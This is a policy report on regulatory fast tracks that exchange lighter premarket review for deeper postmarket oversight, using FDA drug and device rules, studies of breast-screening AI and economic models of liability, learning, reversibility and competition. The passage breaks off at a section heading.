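# Trading faster market access for deeper oversight in AI regulation

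## What is traded when a regulator lets a product in early

Governments control risky products both before and after they reach the market. *Premarket review* is the set of checks a product must pass before its maker may sell or deploy it. *Postmarket oversight* includes monitoring, incident reports, follow-up studies and inspections once people are using the product, as well as the power to take it off the market. Some regulators let a firm reach customers sooner, with less evidence, if it accepts extra duties afterwards. The ordinary route, with full premarket review, is the *standard track*. In this report, a *fast track* is any optional route with lighter premarket review and added duties afterwards.

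Much of the experience with such bargains comes from medicine, particularly from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and many medical devices may go on sale. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces the agency's powers to disasters. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress first required drug makers to prove that their drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide, a pill for morning sickness, caused birth defects, Congress also required them to prove that their drugs worked. Under the system that Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes, the developer bears the burden of proof, so the regulator can keep a product off the market without showing that it is dangerous.

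### What a regulator can learn before and after sale

Evidence gathered before sale allows clear comparisons but covers relatively few people. The firm and the regulator agree in advance on what to measure, and in a controlled trial some patients get the product while others get a comparison treatment. But if a trial of 1,000 patients records no case of some injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at the usual 95% confidence). An injury that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not appear in that trial, but would hurt about 100 people once a million were using the product.

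Once a product is on sale, regulators can draw on data from many people, but that data is harder to interpret. They wait for doctors, insurers and companies to send in reports (passive surveillance) and search health records for patterns of harm (active surveillance). Drug makers must also report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, according to a comparison of FDA powers by the AI Now Institute. Reports alone do not show how many people used the product without trouble, or whether the injured patients would have fallen ill anyway.

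Regulators also have less leverage once a product is on sale. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA has the most power before approval, when the company still needs something from it, and that afterwards the agency can do significantly less and has succeeded less often. So a regulator that lets a product in early gives up some checking when the firm has most reason to cooperate, and in return gets a promise that it will have to enforce once the product is earning money.

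### Why AI strains premarket review

A drug is the same substance in every hospital and every year, but developers update AI software after release. Even without updates, the software can get worse as patients, equipment or clinical habits change, a problem known as data drift. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how to measure AI devices in real use, acknowledges that developers test many of them mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. Such tests can set a baseline, but they do not predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change.

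Performance also varies from place to place. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial breast-screening algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss sites. The product already carried the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. With the same cut-off score for all machines, the software flagged 23.5% of scans from Siemens machines and 5.0% from Philips machines. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens scans and 65.7% on the Philips ones. An executive of the vendor said that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Using a separate cut-off for each machine raised the Philips detection rate to 77.1%. The Philips detection rates are based on only 35 cancers, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The researchers also simulated the software working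 alone, whereas its maker intends it to assist a radiologist.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem over time. The team first tested Google's mammography system on the scans of 115,973 women whom British services had screened in 2015 and 2016. The system found 54.1% of cancers, including those that surfaced up to 39 months later, against 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. The team then ran it at 12 sites in London without letting its results affect patient care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team made the cut-off stricter, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked scans by suspicion as well as before,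 but the score at which an alarm made sense had changed.

Two weeks of live running revealed this, which a bigger archive of old scans probably would not have done. That is a good reason to shift effort to the period after release. But the London patients were safe because nobody acted on the software's output. If the hospitals had relied on it from the first day, it would have flagged two to three times as many women as the human readers did.

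### The five terms of the bargain

Any such bargain has to fix five things:

1. who may enter
2. which check the regulator waives or defers
3. what evidence the firm owes later, and by when
4. who watches the product in the meantime
5. what happens if the product fails, or if the evidence never comes

A hypothetical company has developed new software that reads mammograms and marks suspected cancers. On the standard track, the company would have to complete an accuracy study at several hospitals before selling it.

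The regulator has to decide whether this company may use the fast track. It might admit only firms that have already brought one scan reader through full review and have a clean safety record. But a good record is weaker evidence than it seems, because skill with one product may not carry over to the next. The FDA gave this as one reason for rejecting a petition from Harrison.ai in April 2026, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

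Suppose the regulator lets the company's product in early, deferring the hospital study but still asking for results on an archive of stored scans. Deferring the study is a smaller concession than waiving it, because the company must still do the study, though with the product already on sale.

The parties need to agree on how much evidence the company must provide and by when, and the disease limits their options. Suppose the software catches around 85% of cancers. Measuring that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 cancers. Kelly and colleagues recorded 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women in London, so finding 200 would mean screening roughly 25,000 women, and the company would need that many for each type of machine on which it wants to claim accuracy. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists miss are found only later, which adds at least a year of follow-up.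 A deadline of two and a half years, with interim reports every six months, would be demanding but not unreasonable. The interim reports matter because software that did as badly as the Swiss product did on Philips scans would miss nearly 70 of those 200 cancers by the time the study was complete, though human readers, if the hospitals kept them, would catch some of these.

Someone has to monitor a product that is let in early. The company has the data, but also a motive to interpret it favourably. Hospitals see the patients, but according to a 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI tools after installation in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. Incident reports will not fill the gap, because staff rarely file them for devices and cannot report a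 missed cancer that nobody knows about. Even false alarms can be hard to recognise. Carey relates the FDA's point that a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on software that works without a radiologist, describes one remedy, in which radiologists check a random sample of the scans that the AI called normal. The invented company could pay an independent laboratory to do this and send the results straight to the regulator. Cancer is so rare among such scans that the sample would have to be large.

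The study may show that the software misses too many cancers, in which case the regulator can end the permission or narrow it to the machines on which the software works. Or the company may not deliver the study, because hospitals drop out or because it loses interest once sales are good. Delay costs the company money if the permission lapses on the due date unless satisfactory results have been filed, but the company profits from delay if the permission continues until the regulator makes a case for ending it.

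### How the terms appear in practice

*Accelerated approval* of drugs is the closest existing counterpart. The FDA approves a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, usually its effect on a *surrogate endpoint*. This is a measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as longer life. The effect has to be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the maker must then complete a *confirmatory trial* to show that the benefit exists.

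The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets out the remaining terms. The maker has a target date for completing the confirmatory trial and reports progress about every 180 days. If it does not pursue the trial with due diligence, the agency can, but need not, use an expedited procedure to withdraw the approval. The agency also generally intends to withhold approval until the trial has begun enrolling patients, because recruitment can get harder once the drug is on the market. Among cancer drugs whose benefit is eventually confirmed, the median time from accelerated approval to confirmation is about three years. Until then, patients may be taking a drug that does not help them, and doctors know less about its rare or delayed harms because the trials were smaller or shorter.

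*510(k) clearance* is permission to sell a medical device in the United States because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It is for devices of low to moderate risk. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that high-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness. According to Carey, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, so it is in practice the standard route for scan-reading software.

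*Enforcement discretion* is a regulator's stated decision not to enforce a rule that still applies. Under this policy, makers of low-risk products can start selling without advance approval, but the FDA can still enforce the rule later if unexpected risks emerge, according to the US National Institutes of Health explainer *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024). In January 2026 the agency extended the policy to some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate (FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Enforcement discretion need not involve a bargain, but a regulator can attach duties to it, as the FDA does in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

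Outside medicine, regulators usually make this trade through a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised, time-limited scheme in which firms test products under relaxed or adapted rules. A *safe harbour* gives legal protection to firms that meet stated conditions. Regulators can offer this protection as the reward where there is no premarket check to relax, as is broadly the case for AI models in the United States.

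### Arrangements that resemble the bargain

Deregulation removes a check without requiring anything in return. A fast track can turn into deregulation if the promised evidence never arrives and the regulator doesn't pursue it.

Risk tiers also give some products a lighter review, but the regulator assigns the tier. The FDA requires full approval for high-risk devices and exempts most of the lowest-risk ones from premarket review. A firm cannot move its device to a lower tier by promising more data later, and firms with low-tier devices take on no extra obligations in return for the lighter review.

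*Priority review* changes only how quickly the regulator reviews an application. FDA's *Priority Review* gives the agency's goal as 6 months instead of the usual 10, with the same scientific standard and quality of evidence. The US drug designation "Fast Track" causes more confusion because, despite its name, it does not by itself replace premarket evidence with later duties. The FDA describes it as a process to help develop drugs for serious conditions with an unmet medical need and to speed their review.

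A firm may also stage its own release, starting with a few customers and adding more as its confidence grows. It can learn a great deal this way, but it sets the stages itself, decides what counts as a bad result, and can hurry the schedule when a competitor launches. Under *staged authorisation*, a regulator makes those decisions. It first permits narrow, supervised use, then widens the permission as evidence from use accumulates.

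The value of a fast track depends on whether it stays optional in practice and whether it leaves people safer than the standard track would. A firm may be legally free to keep to the standard track, but if its rivals reach customers a year or two earlier, it could lose the market by doing so. A legally optional scheme that firms cannot refuse without losing their market is a *de facto mandate*. The safety comparison includes the patients who got a good product early as well as those harmed by a bad one before the evidence came in.

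## When later monitoring can replace earlier review: economic models

A fast track can leave people safer only if oversight after release makes up for the review the regulator gave up. Economists first studied a simpler version of this problem, where a government can require precautions before an activity starts or let victims sue after it causes harm. Lawsuits differ from postmarket oversight because a court can award damages while the product stays on sale. But a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and the early models show when that reason is strong enough for a regulator to demand less in advance.

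### Safety rules and lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared rules and lawsuits on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits have an advantage on the first point because a firm often understands the dangers of its own activity better than a regulator does. If it must pay for the harm it causes, it will take more care when the danger is greater. Lawsuits can also be cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after an accident.

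Lawsuits work badly when the firm is too poor to pay. A firm with $1 million in assets would lose the same amount in a $1 million accident as in a $100 million one, so the larger risk gives it no extra reason for care. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay its damages in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem. Lawsuits also fail when nobody brings them, because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is spread thinly over many people.

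Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put these points into a formal model. Each firm decides how much to spend on care, and more spending makes an accident less likely. The firm knows how much harm its own accident would do, while the regulator knows only the range across firms. The best outcome for society minimises

cost of care + (chance of an accident × harm).

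A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

cost of care + (chance of an accident × chance of a suit × harm or assets, whichever is less).

A firm that can be sued for harm spends too little on safety unless a suit is certain and it can pay the damages in full. A regulator that cannot tell firms apart must set one standard for all of them, and the best it can do is choose the level that suits the average firm. Safe firms then spend too much and dangerous ones too little.

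Combining regulation with liability usually works better than using either alone. Fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms spend more on care than the rule requires, so the regulator can lower the requirement and let safer firms spend less. Shavell illustrated this with firms whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without lawsuits, the best rule would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

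| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better tool on its own | Best required spending with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 |

When each firm has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, none spends more than the rule requires. Lawsuits then add nothing to the rule's effect, so the regulator cannot relax it.

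According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), a revised EU directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software from December 2026, so victims need not prove carelessness. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, which leaves other claims to national law. Strict liability should make victims more likely to sue and win, but it does not help a small company pay for a large disaster.

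Many legal systems use negligence instead, under which a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published in the American Economic Review in 1990) studies firms that do not know exactly how much care the court will require. Even though these firms can pay and their victims always sue, they may choose the wrong level of care.

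If firms are slightly unsure how a court will judge their precautions, they take too much care, because a little extra spending greatly improves their chance of winning. If they are very unsure, they take too little, because they might lose even with the right level of care or win with less, so a bit more spending hardly changes the odds. The paper's example of large uncertainty is genetic engineering, since a court dealing with a new technology has little to go on.

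In this model, a minimum safety rule always makes firms more careful. That helps if they would otherwise take too little care and hurts if they are already too cautious. Where a rule does help, the regulator should set it below the level of care that society wants, because fear of the courts will lead firms to take the remaining care.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found a gap in the proof. It used average damages across all accidents, but it needed the average across only those for which a court would hold the firm liable. They repaired it by assuming that courts award expected rather than actual damages, and that the chance of an accident does not depend on the factors that shape the court's view. These assumptions are mild, but they narrow the cases that the result covers.

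Both models support relaxing a safety rule when later penalties work well, but not dropping it. Neither model includes the chance to learn more about a product over time, which is the main attraction of a fast track.

### Learning before and after launch

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) added learning to the problem. A product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Before launch, the firm pays for tests. After launch, ordinary use provides evidence at no cost but causes harm if the product is bad. All the evidence is noisy and public, and everyone uses it to update the probability that the product is good.

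A regulator that could control every decision would use three cut-offs for the probability that a product is beneficial. With invented numbers, it might drop the product if the probability fell to 20% during testing, launch it at 80%, and withdraw it if the probability later fell to 40%. At 60%, a product already on the market could stay, but one still in testing could not launch yet, because the regulator can still learn more about it without exposing anyone.

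The firm wants something else. In the model it earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. The authors compare three remedies:

- liability, as a charge for every month that a bad product is on sale
- a power to order withdrawal
- authorisation, which gives a regulator control of both approval and withdrawal

Under all three, the firm decides how long to keep testing before it gives up.

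The best mix of approval, withdrawal and liability rules depends on how much of a good product's value goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all of it, full liability is enough on its own. If patients value a drug far above its price, however, the firm pays for all the testing but collects only part of the benefit, so it gives up too soon, and liability would make it give up even sooner. Once this outside benefit is large enough, the best policy drops liability and sets lower cut-offs for both approval and withdrawal. When the outside benefit is smaller, firms test too much because they persist with poor products in the hope of a lucky result. The regulator then keeps both cut-offs at their ideal levels and uses liability to discourage the excess testing.

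The model gives the fast-track bargain only limited support. It recommends easier approval for products with large outside benefits, but it also recommends easier treatment after launch, because the threat of withdrawal also discourages testing. A regulator that pairs easier approval with stricter withdrawal rules needs another justification, such as getting evidence or acting on it sooner.

Henry and colleagues also compared their results with real industries. They describe US aircraft regulation as lenient. The Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days, and one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. They consider this broadly consistent with their model, in which an optimal regulator is never stricter than the ideal. But they acknowledge in their conclusion that industry influence could produce the same leniency. Two 737 MAX aircraft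 also crashed after certification, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The comparison shows that regulators are often lenient, but it is weak evidence that they should be.

### Reversibility

Withdrawing an approval is free in that model. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied the case where it is costly. A regulator allows or blocks an activity without knowing whether it will do good. If the regulator allows the activity, it learns the answer after a first period and can then stop the activity.

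Suppose a product has a 40% chance of producing 10 units of benefit in the first period and a 60% chance of producing 10 units of harm. On average it does harm, so a regulator that could decide only once should block it. But suppose the regulator can remove the product after the first period if it turns out to be bad, and the second period is three times as long as the first. Allowing the product then loses 2 units on average in the first period and gains 12 on average in the second, with a 60% chance that the product has to be removed. The regulator should allow it if removal costs less than about 17 units and block it otherwise.

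If removing a product later costs little, a regulator can be justified in allowing it onto the market even when it expects the product to do more harm than good. The regulator can accept a higher removal cost when the later period is longer or the uncertainty is greater, because it gains more from learning whether the product is harmful. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for early access if the regulator can undo its decision, and a much weaker one otherwise.

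### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how fast removal has to be. One unit is the benefit a good product provides in a month.

- A product is bad with probability *p* = 0.2.
- Premarket review blocks a share *d* = 0.7 of bad products and delays every product by *R* = 12 months.
- A good product yields *b* = 1 a month, and a bad one costs *h* = 5 a month.
- The regulator removes bad products after *T*₀ = 36 months under ordinary oversight and after *T* months under deep oversight.

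The standard track combines full review with ordinary oversight. The fast track skips review and relies on deep oversight. Its net gain per product is

(1 − *p*)*bR* + *p*(1 − *d*)*h*(*T*₀ − *T*) − *pdhT*.

The term (1 − *p*)*bR* is the value of earlier access. Four in five products are good, and each good one gives its users 12 extra months of benefit, so the term equals 9.6 units.

Monitoring also brings a gain by removing bad products that review would have missed. These make up 6% of all products, and each costs 5 units a month, so every month cut from their time on sale saves an average of 0.3 units per product. The total gain per product is 0.3 × (36 − *T*).

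The last term, *pdhT*, is the harm added by skipping review. Review would have blocked 14% of all products, and on the fast track these do harm until the regulator removes them. This harm is 0.7 units a month, or 0.7*T* in total.

Together these give the fast track a net gain of 20.4 − *T* units per product, where *T* is the number of months it takes to remove a bad product. The fast track gains 14.4 units if deep oversight removes bad products in 6 months, breaks even at 20.4 months, and loses 9.6 units at 30 months. If the promised oversight turns out to be no better than the ordinary kind, removal still takes 36 months and the loss is 15.6 units.

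Of the 14.4 units the fast track gains at 6 months, 9 come from catching products that review missed, and a regulator could get those 9 by adding deep oversight to the standard track. Compared with full review followed by equally deep oversight, the fast track gains only 9.6 − 0.7*T*, which is 5.4 units at 6 months and zero at 13.7 months. The 14.4-unit figure is right only if the regulator cannot get deep oversight any other way, perhaps because firms will share their data only in return for faster market access.

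The formula also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the same number of people use the product every month from launch, and that removing the product is free and ends the harm completely. It also assumes that neither review nor oversight ever keeps a good product off the market, and that makers bring the same mix of products to either track. Economists have used real data to estimate comparable trade-offs for heart stents, but most regulators considering a fast track would have to guess at several of the formula's values.

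The case for the fast track is stronger if review sometimes blocks good products by mistake. If review blocked a tenth of good products, and each would otherwise have been used for five years, the break-even would rise from 20.4 to about 24 months, though the other assumptions have a larger effect.

### Harm that removal cannot undo

Suppose every bad product also does 50 units of irreparable damage on release. Review would have prevented this for 14% of all products, so the fast track loses another 7 units per product on average, and the break-even falls to 13.4 months. If the damage exceeds about 146 units, or roughly 12 years of a good product's benefit, the fast track does worse than review even if bad products are removed immediately.

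A small chance of catastrophe can also rule out the fast track. A bad product with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 150,000 units of damage adds 150 units of expected harm, which is enough to do so. Lawsuits would not help much, since few firms could pay for such a disaster. Sometimes a product cannot be removed, such as an AI model whose published weights (the numbers that make it work) have been copied by others.

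Staged authorisation can limit this damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a policy of this kind for AI, in which the regulator decides whether a system may go straight to the public or must first go through a sandbox, then releases or withdraws the system based on what the regulator has learned. In the paper's model, a tax on harm works less well because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what developers expect.

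In the worked example, suppose that releasing a bad product to everyone does 100 units of irreversible damage, and that removing it takes 6 months. An open fast track then gains almost nothing (0.4 units). If the regulator limits the product to a tenth of its users for the first year, the gain is about 15 units. Users get much less early benefit, but the limit prevents nine-tenths of the irreversible damage from bad products. This works only if a tenth of the users are enough to expose a bad product within those 6 months, and they may not be if the injury is rare.

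### Growing use and dependence

In the formula, growing use gives the regulator more time to remove bad products. Suppose that use doubles a year after launch, and that the product becomes obsolete on the same date whichever track it took. A year's delay then loses 12 months of a good product's use at the doubled level, and the bad products that slip past review also do more harm during their 36 months on sale. The break-even therefore rises to 24.6 months. But beyond that point each further month adds 2 units of harm instead of 1, so a regulator that misses the deadline by a long way does more damage than it would if use were constant.

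Users may also come to depend on a product. A hospital that has laid off radiologists because software reads some of its scans cannot easily switch the software off. If removing each bad product costs 20 units, the break-even falls to 17.6 months, because the fast track admits more products that the regulator will have to remove.

Dependence can also stop removal altogether. Suppose a product does only half a unit of harm a month and has 36 months of use left. Keeping it would cause 18 more units of harm and removing it would cause 20, so a regulator that considers only future harm will leave it on the market. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator likewise keeps some products that it should never have allowed.

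They also show that a firm will make removal costlier than is best for society if it can. Their example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began integrating the two platforms, making a forced break-up more expensive. A fast-track regulator could respond by requiring firms to keep an alternative available. For example, a hospital trying new software might have to keep enough radiologists to work without it.

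### Who holds the data, and how fast the regulator acts

If makers control the monitoring data, the break-even time to removal stays the same but becomes harder to meet. Suppose that deep oversight would remove bad products after 6 months if makers reported honestly, but that some makers hide the evidence and keep their bad products on the market for the full 36 months. The average time to removal reaches the break-even of 20.4 months when makers hide 48% of bad products. A scheme could therefore tolerate a fair amount of concealment and still come out ahead, if the other assumptions hold. It can tolerate much less if the alternative is full review with the same monitoring.

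Later monitoring can sometimes work even when only the firm learns how well its product is doing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren describe a case in which such a firm's profits rise with the benefit to society. The firm may then behave better than it otherwise would, to convince the regulator that the product should stay on the market. After a merger, for instance, it might keep prices low to show that the merger cut its costs. This does not work if the firm earns more when the product is worse, as a lender might by selling an unsuitable mortgage to people who misunderstand it. Makers of medical software could be in either position, depending on whether hospitals can tell good software from bad.

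A regulator may also act slowly once it has the evidence. If monitoring exposes a bad product after 6 months, the fast track is worthwhile only if the regulator completes the withdrawal within another 14.4 months. A company that contests the decision for two years would push the withdrawal past that limit. Drug regulators have sometimes taken years to remove a product after its follow-up trial failed.

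Faster removal may also deter firms from launching products that would do good on average, if they fear that the regulator will force them out. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest compensating firms for the cost of removal, or promising in advance to tolerate products that turn out slightly harmful. Such a promise is hard to keep or check, because the decision to withdraw a product usually rests on judgement rather than a fixed rule.

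### Which products makers bring

The share of bad products may depend on the track, because a firm that doubts its product would pass review has the most reason to avoid review. If this raised the share of bad products on the fast track from 20% to 40%, the break-even would fall from 20.4 to 14.4 months. A scheme that looks good when a regulator tests it on typical products could therefore do badly once firms choose their own track.

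Firms may also put less effort into looking for problems before launch. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The regulator can investigate, impose fines or ban the product only after launch.

They find that if the regime leads the regulator to act efficiently after launch, the firm doesn't investigate. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves the product on sale unless it has proof of harm, so a firm that found such proof would only expose itself to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless it knows how harmful it is. The firm could avoid the ban by finding out, but the fine would then take all the profit. To get firms to investigate, the regulator has to commit to decisions that look inefficient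 later, such as banning products without proof even when the expected harm is small, or limiting fines when it is large.

Their model covers products that the maker cannot easily modify, so it applies better to chemicals than to software. A developer that can fix a fault has more reason to look for one. But a fast track that relies on later monitoring could still weaken the checks that firms now make on their own. Figueroa and colleagues find that in a winner-take-all race, each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because effort spent looking for harm makes the firm more likely to lose.

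## Whether competition makes an optional fast track compulsory

Competition also affects whether a firm can turn down a fast track. A company may prefer full review because it expects its product to pass, or because it does not want a regulator checking on it for years. Whether it can realistically choose full review depends on how much business it would lose to a rival that launched first.

### A game between two firms

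Suppose two similar firms are about to launch similar products. If both use the standard track, they enter the market together and each earns 10 units of profit. If only one takes the fast track, it earns an extra 6 units from its lead and the other firm loses 5. Deep oversight costs each firm on the fast track *c* units. If both take the fast track, they again enter together, so both pay for the oversight without gaining a lead.

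| Cost of oversight (*c*) | Both standard | One fast, one standard | Both fast | Who takes the fast track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 each | 14 and 5 | 8 each | Both |
| 5.5 | 10 each | 10.5 and 5 | 4.5 each | One |
| 7 | 10 each | 9 and 5 | 3 each | Neither |

When oversight costs 2 units, a firm earns more on the fast track whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if its rival stays on the standard track, and 8 instead of 5 if its rival also takes the fast track. Both firms therefore take the fast track and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and here it makes a legally optional track compulsory in practice.

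If the fast track costs 5.5 units, a firm gains half a unit by taking it alone. Following a rival onto it would leave the firm with 4.5 units instead of 5, so one firm takes the fast track and the other accepts being late. At a cost of 7, the fast track isn't worth taking even for a firm that would gain a lead.

A firm will join the fast track first if oversight costs less than a lead is worth, and it will follow a rival if oversight costs less than the firm would lose by lagging. Firms may therefore be unwilling to go first but willing to follow. Suppose that each firm has 10 units if neither joins, a lead adds 5, lagging takes away 6, and oversight costs 5.5. Going first would leave a firm with 9.5 units instead of 10, so neither does. But if one did, the other would follow, to get 4.5 instead of 4. A fast track like this could go unused for years, and then other firms could join quickly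 once one had.

So far in this example, the firms gain nothing from entering early together, but in practice they would probably sell for longer. If the extra months bring 3 units to any firm on the fast track, and oversight costs 2, both firms earn 11, more than on the standard track. They are not really compelled to join, since a firm with no competitors would also do so.

With these extra sales, a monopolist would accept oversight costing up to 3 units. A firm with a rival on the fast track would accept up to 8, because refusing would leave it with only 5 units of profit. If oversight costs between 3 and 8, both firms join only because of each other, and both would be better off without the scheme. Competition therefore lets a regulator demand more than twice as much oversight for the same early access. That may be good for the public, since the oversight could reduce harm by more than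 the firms lose in profit.

But the firms' decision to join doesn't depend on whether the oversight works. They would join just as readily if the regulator collected costly reports and never read them, so high uptake is not evidence that a scheme makes anyone safer.

### When staying out looks like an admission

A firm may also join because refusing looks suspicious. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1981. Suppose several companies sell software that reads mammograms, and the share of cancers caught varies by product, spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, but hospitals cannot find it out themselves.

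If no company publishes, hospitals will assume each one is at the average, 80%. Companies above 80% then have a reason to publish. Once they do, hospitals expect only 70% from the rest, so companies above 70% publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If proving its accuracy costs a company as much as 5 extra percentage points of accuracy would be worth to it, companies above 70% publish and the rest stay silent. If proof costs as much as 20 points would be worth, nobody publishes. Hospitals then learn little from a company's silence, because good companies are silent too.

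Competition could push firms to join an optional fast track in two ways. Firms may fear that rivals who join will reach the market first, a pressure they would feel even if the list of members were secret. If the list is public, they may also fear that customers will wonder why they stayed out, even if the scheme gets nobody to market sooner. A regulator that wanted to keep its scheme optional could ease the first pressure by speeding up the standard track, but that would not ease the second.

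Joining a fast track is also an ambiguous signal of a firm's quality. The firm has agreed to let the regulator watch it closely, but it has also avoided full review, which customers might take as a sign that it feared failing. Membership is evidence of quality only if the regulator tests for quality before admitting firms, which some regulators don't do.

In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) studied a voluntary scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran for industrial and other facilities. The agency described the scheme's members as top environmental performers but never compared them with other facilities. In 2007 its own Inspector General found that some members emitted more toxic pollution than their sector's average. Members differed from other facilities mainly in that they liked public recognition and contact with officials and community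 groups. Managers at facilities that stayed out often preferred to work without publicity, so staying out was weak evidence that a facility had something to hide.

### Voluntary promises in an AI race

A fast track lets a firm reach the market sooner if it accepts oversight. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the harder case, in which accepting safety rules slows a firm down. Two AI developers race for a large prize. In every round, each developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has won.

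In the paper's main example, a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, both developers skip precautions and are better off on average for it. If it is above about 78%, both take precautions without outside pressure. In between, both would be better off if both took precautions, but each is tempted to skip them. Punishing all skipping of precautions can solve that problem, but it can also discourage skipping them in the low-risk range, where doing so is worthwhile in the model. A regulator often can't tell in advance which range a new technology falls into.

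In the model, the two developers can therefore promise each other that they will take precautions. The promise binds only if both make it. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow the violator down, but nobody punishes a developer that never promised.

Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy the more successful ones. With voluntary promises, most developers took precautions in the middle range and remained free to take risks in the low range. Refusing to promise brings no advantage in the middle range, because a developer willing to promise also skips precautions if its rival refuses. The arrangement depends on punishment hurting a developer that breaks its promise much more than it hurts the punisher. When the difference was too small, some developers promised to be careful and then cut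 corners.

The model's results support voluntary schemes, but they reflect only the developers' own gains and losses, which is why a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable. If a disaster also hurt the public, society should want developers to be free to refuse in a narrower range of cases, perhaps a very narrow one.

Han and colleagues also point out that a vaccine maker cannot collect its prize until regulators approve the vaccine, while most AI developers can simply release their product. A regulator that cannot offer faster entry could instead make each developer's promise depend on its rivals' promises.

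### New drugs in the United States

At first sight, drug makers seem to find faster routes hard to refuse. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 33 of the 46 new drugs that the agency's drug centre approved in 2025, or 72%, used at least one of its four expedited programmes. But these programmes ask very different things of a firm:

| Programme | New drugs in 2025 | What it mainly offers |
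|---|---|---|
| Priority review | 21 (46%) | A decision in about 6 months instead of 10 |
| Fast Track | 18 (39%) | More contact with the FDA and review of the application in parts |
| Breakthrough therapy | 15 (33%) | The Fast Track features plus intensive guidance |
| Accelerated approval | 11 (24%) | Approval on early evidence, with studies owed afterwards |

Many drugs used more than one programme. Only accelerated approval adds duties once the drug is on sale, so the relevant share is the 24% of drugs that used it. The other three programmes place little burden on firms, so few eligible firms probably turn them down. The figures also cover only a single year, so they cannot show whether pressure on firms has been growing.

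Some of the 2025 approvals look like the two-firm game. Hernexeos and Hyrnuo, which treat lung cancers with HER2 mutations, both received accelerated approval that year. So did Vanrafia and Voyxact, which treat the kidney disease IgA nephropathy. A maker that waited for longer trials might have found a rival's drug already in use. But each maker might have chosen accelerated approval even without a rival, because it brings in revenue earlier, and approval records are not enough to distinguish the two motives.

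Firms also cannot choose these programmes freely, because the FDA reserves them for serious conditions. The 13 drugs that used none of them include treatments for dry eye and menopausal hot flushes, so many firms on the ordinary route may not have been eligible for a faster one.

### A customs scheme that firms struggle to refuse

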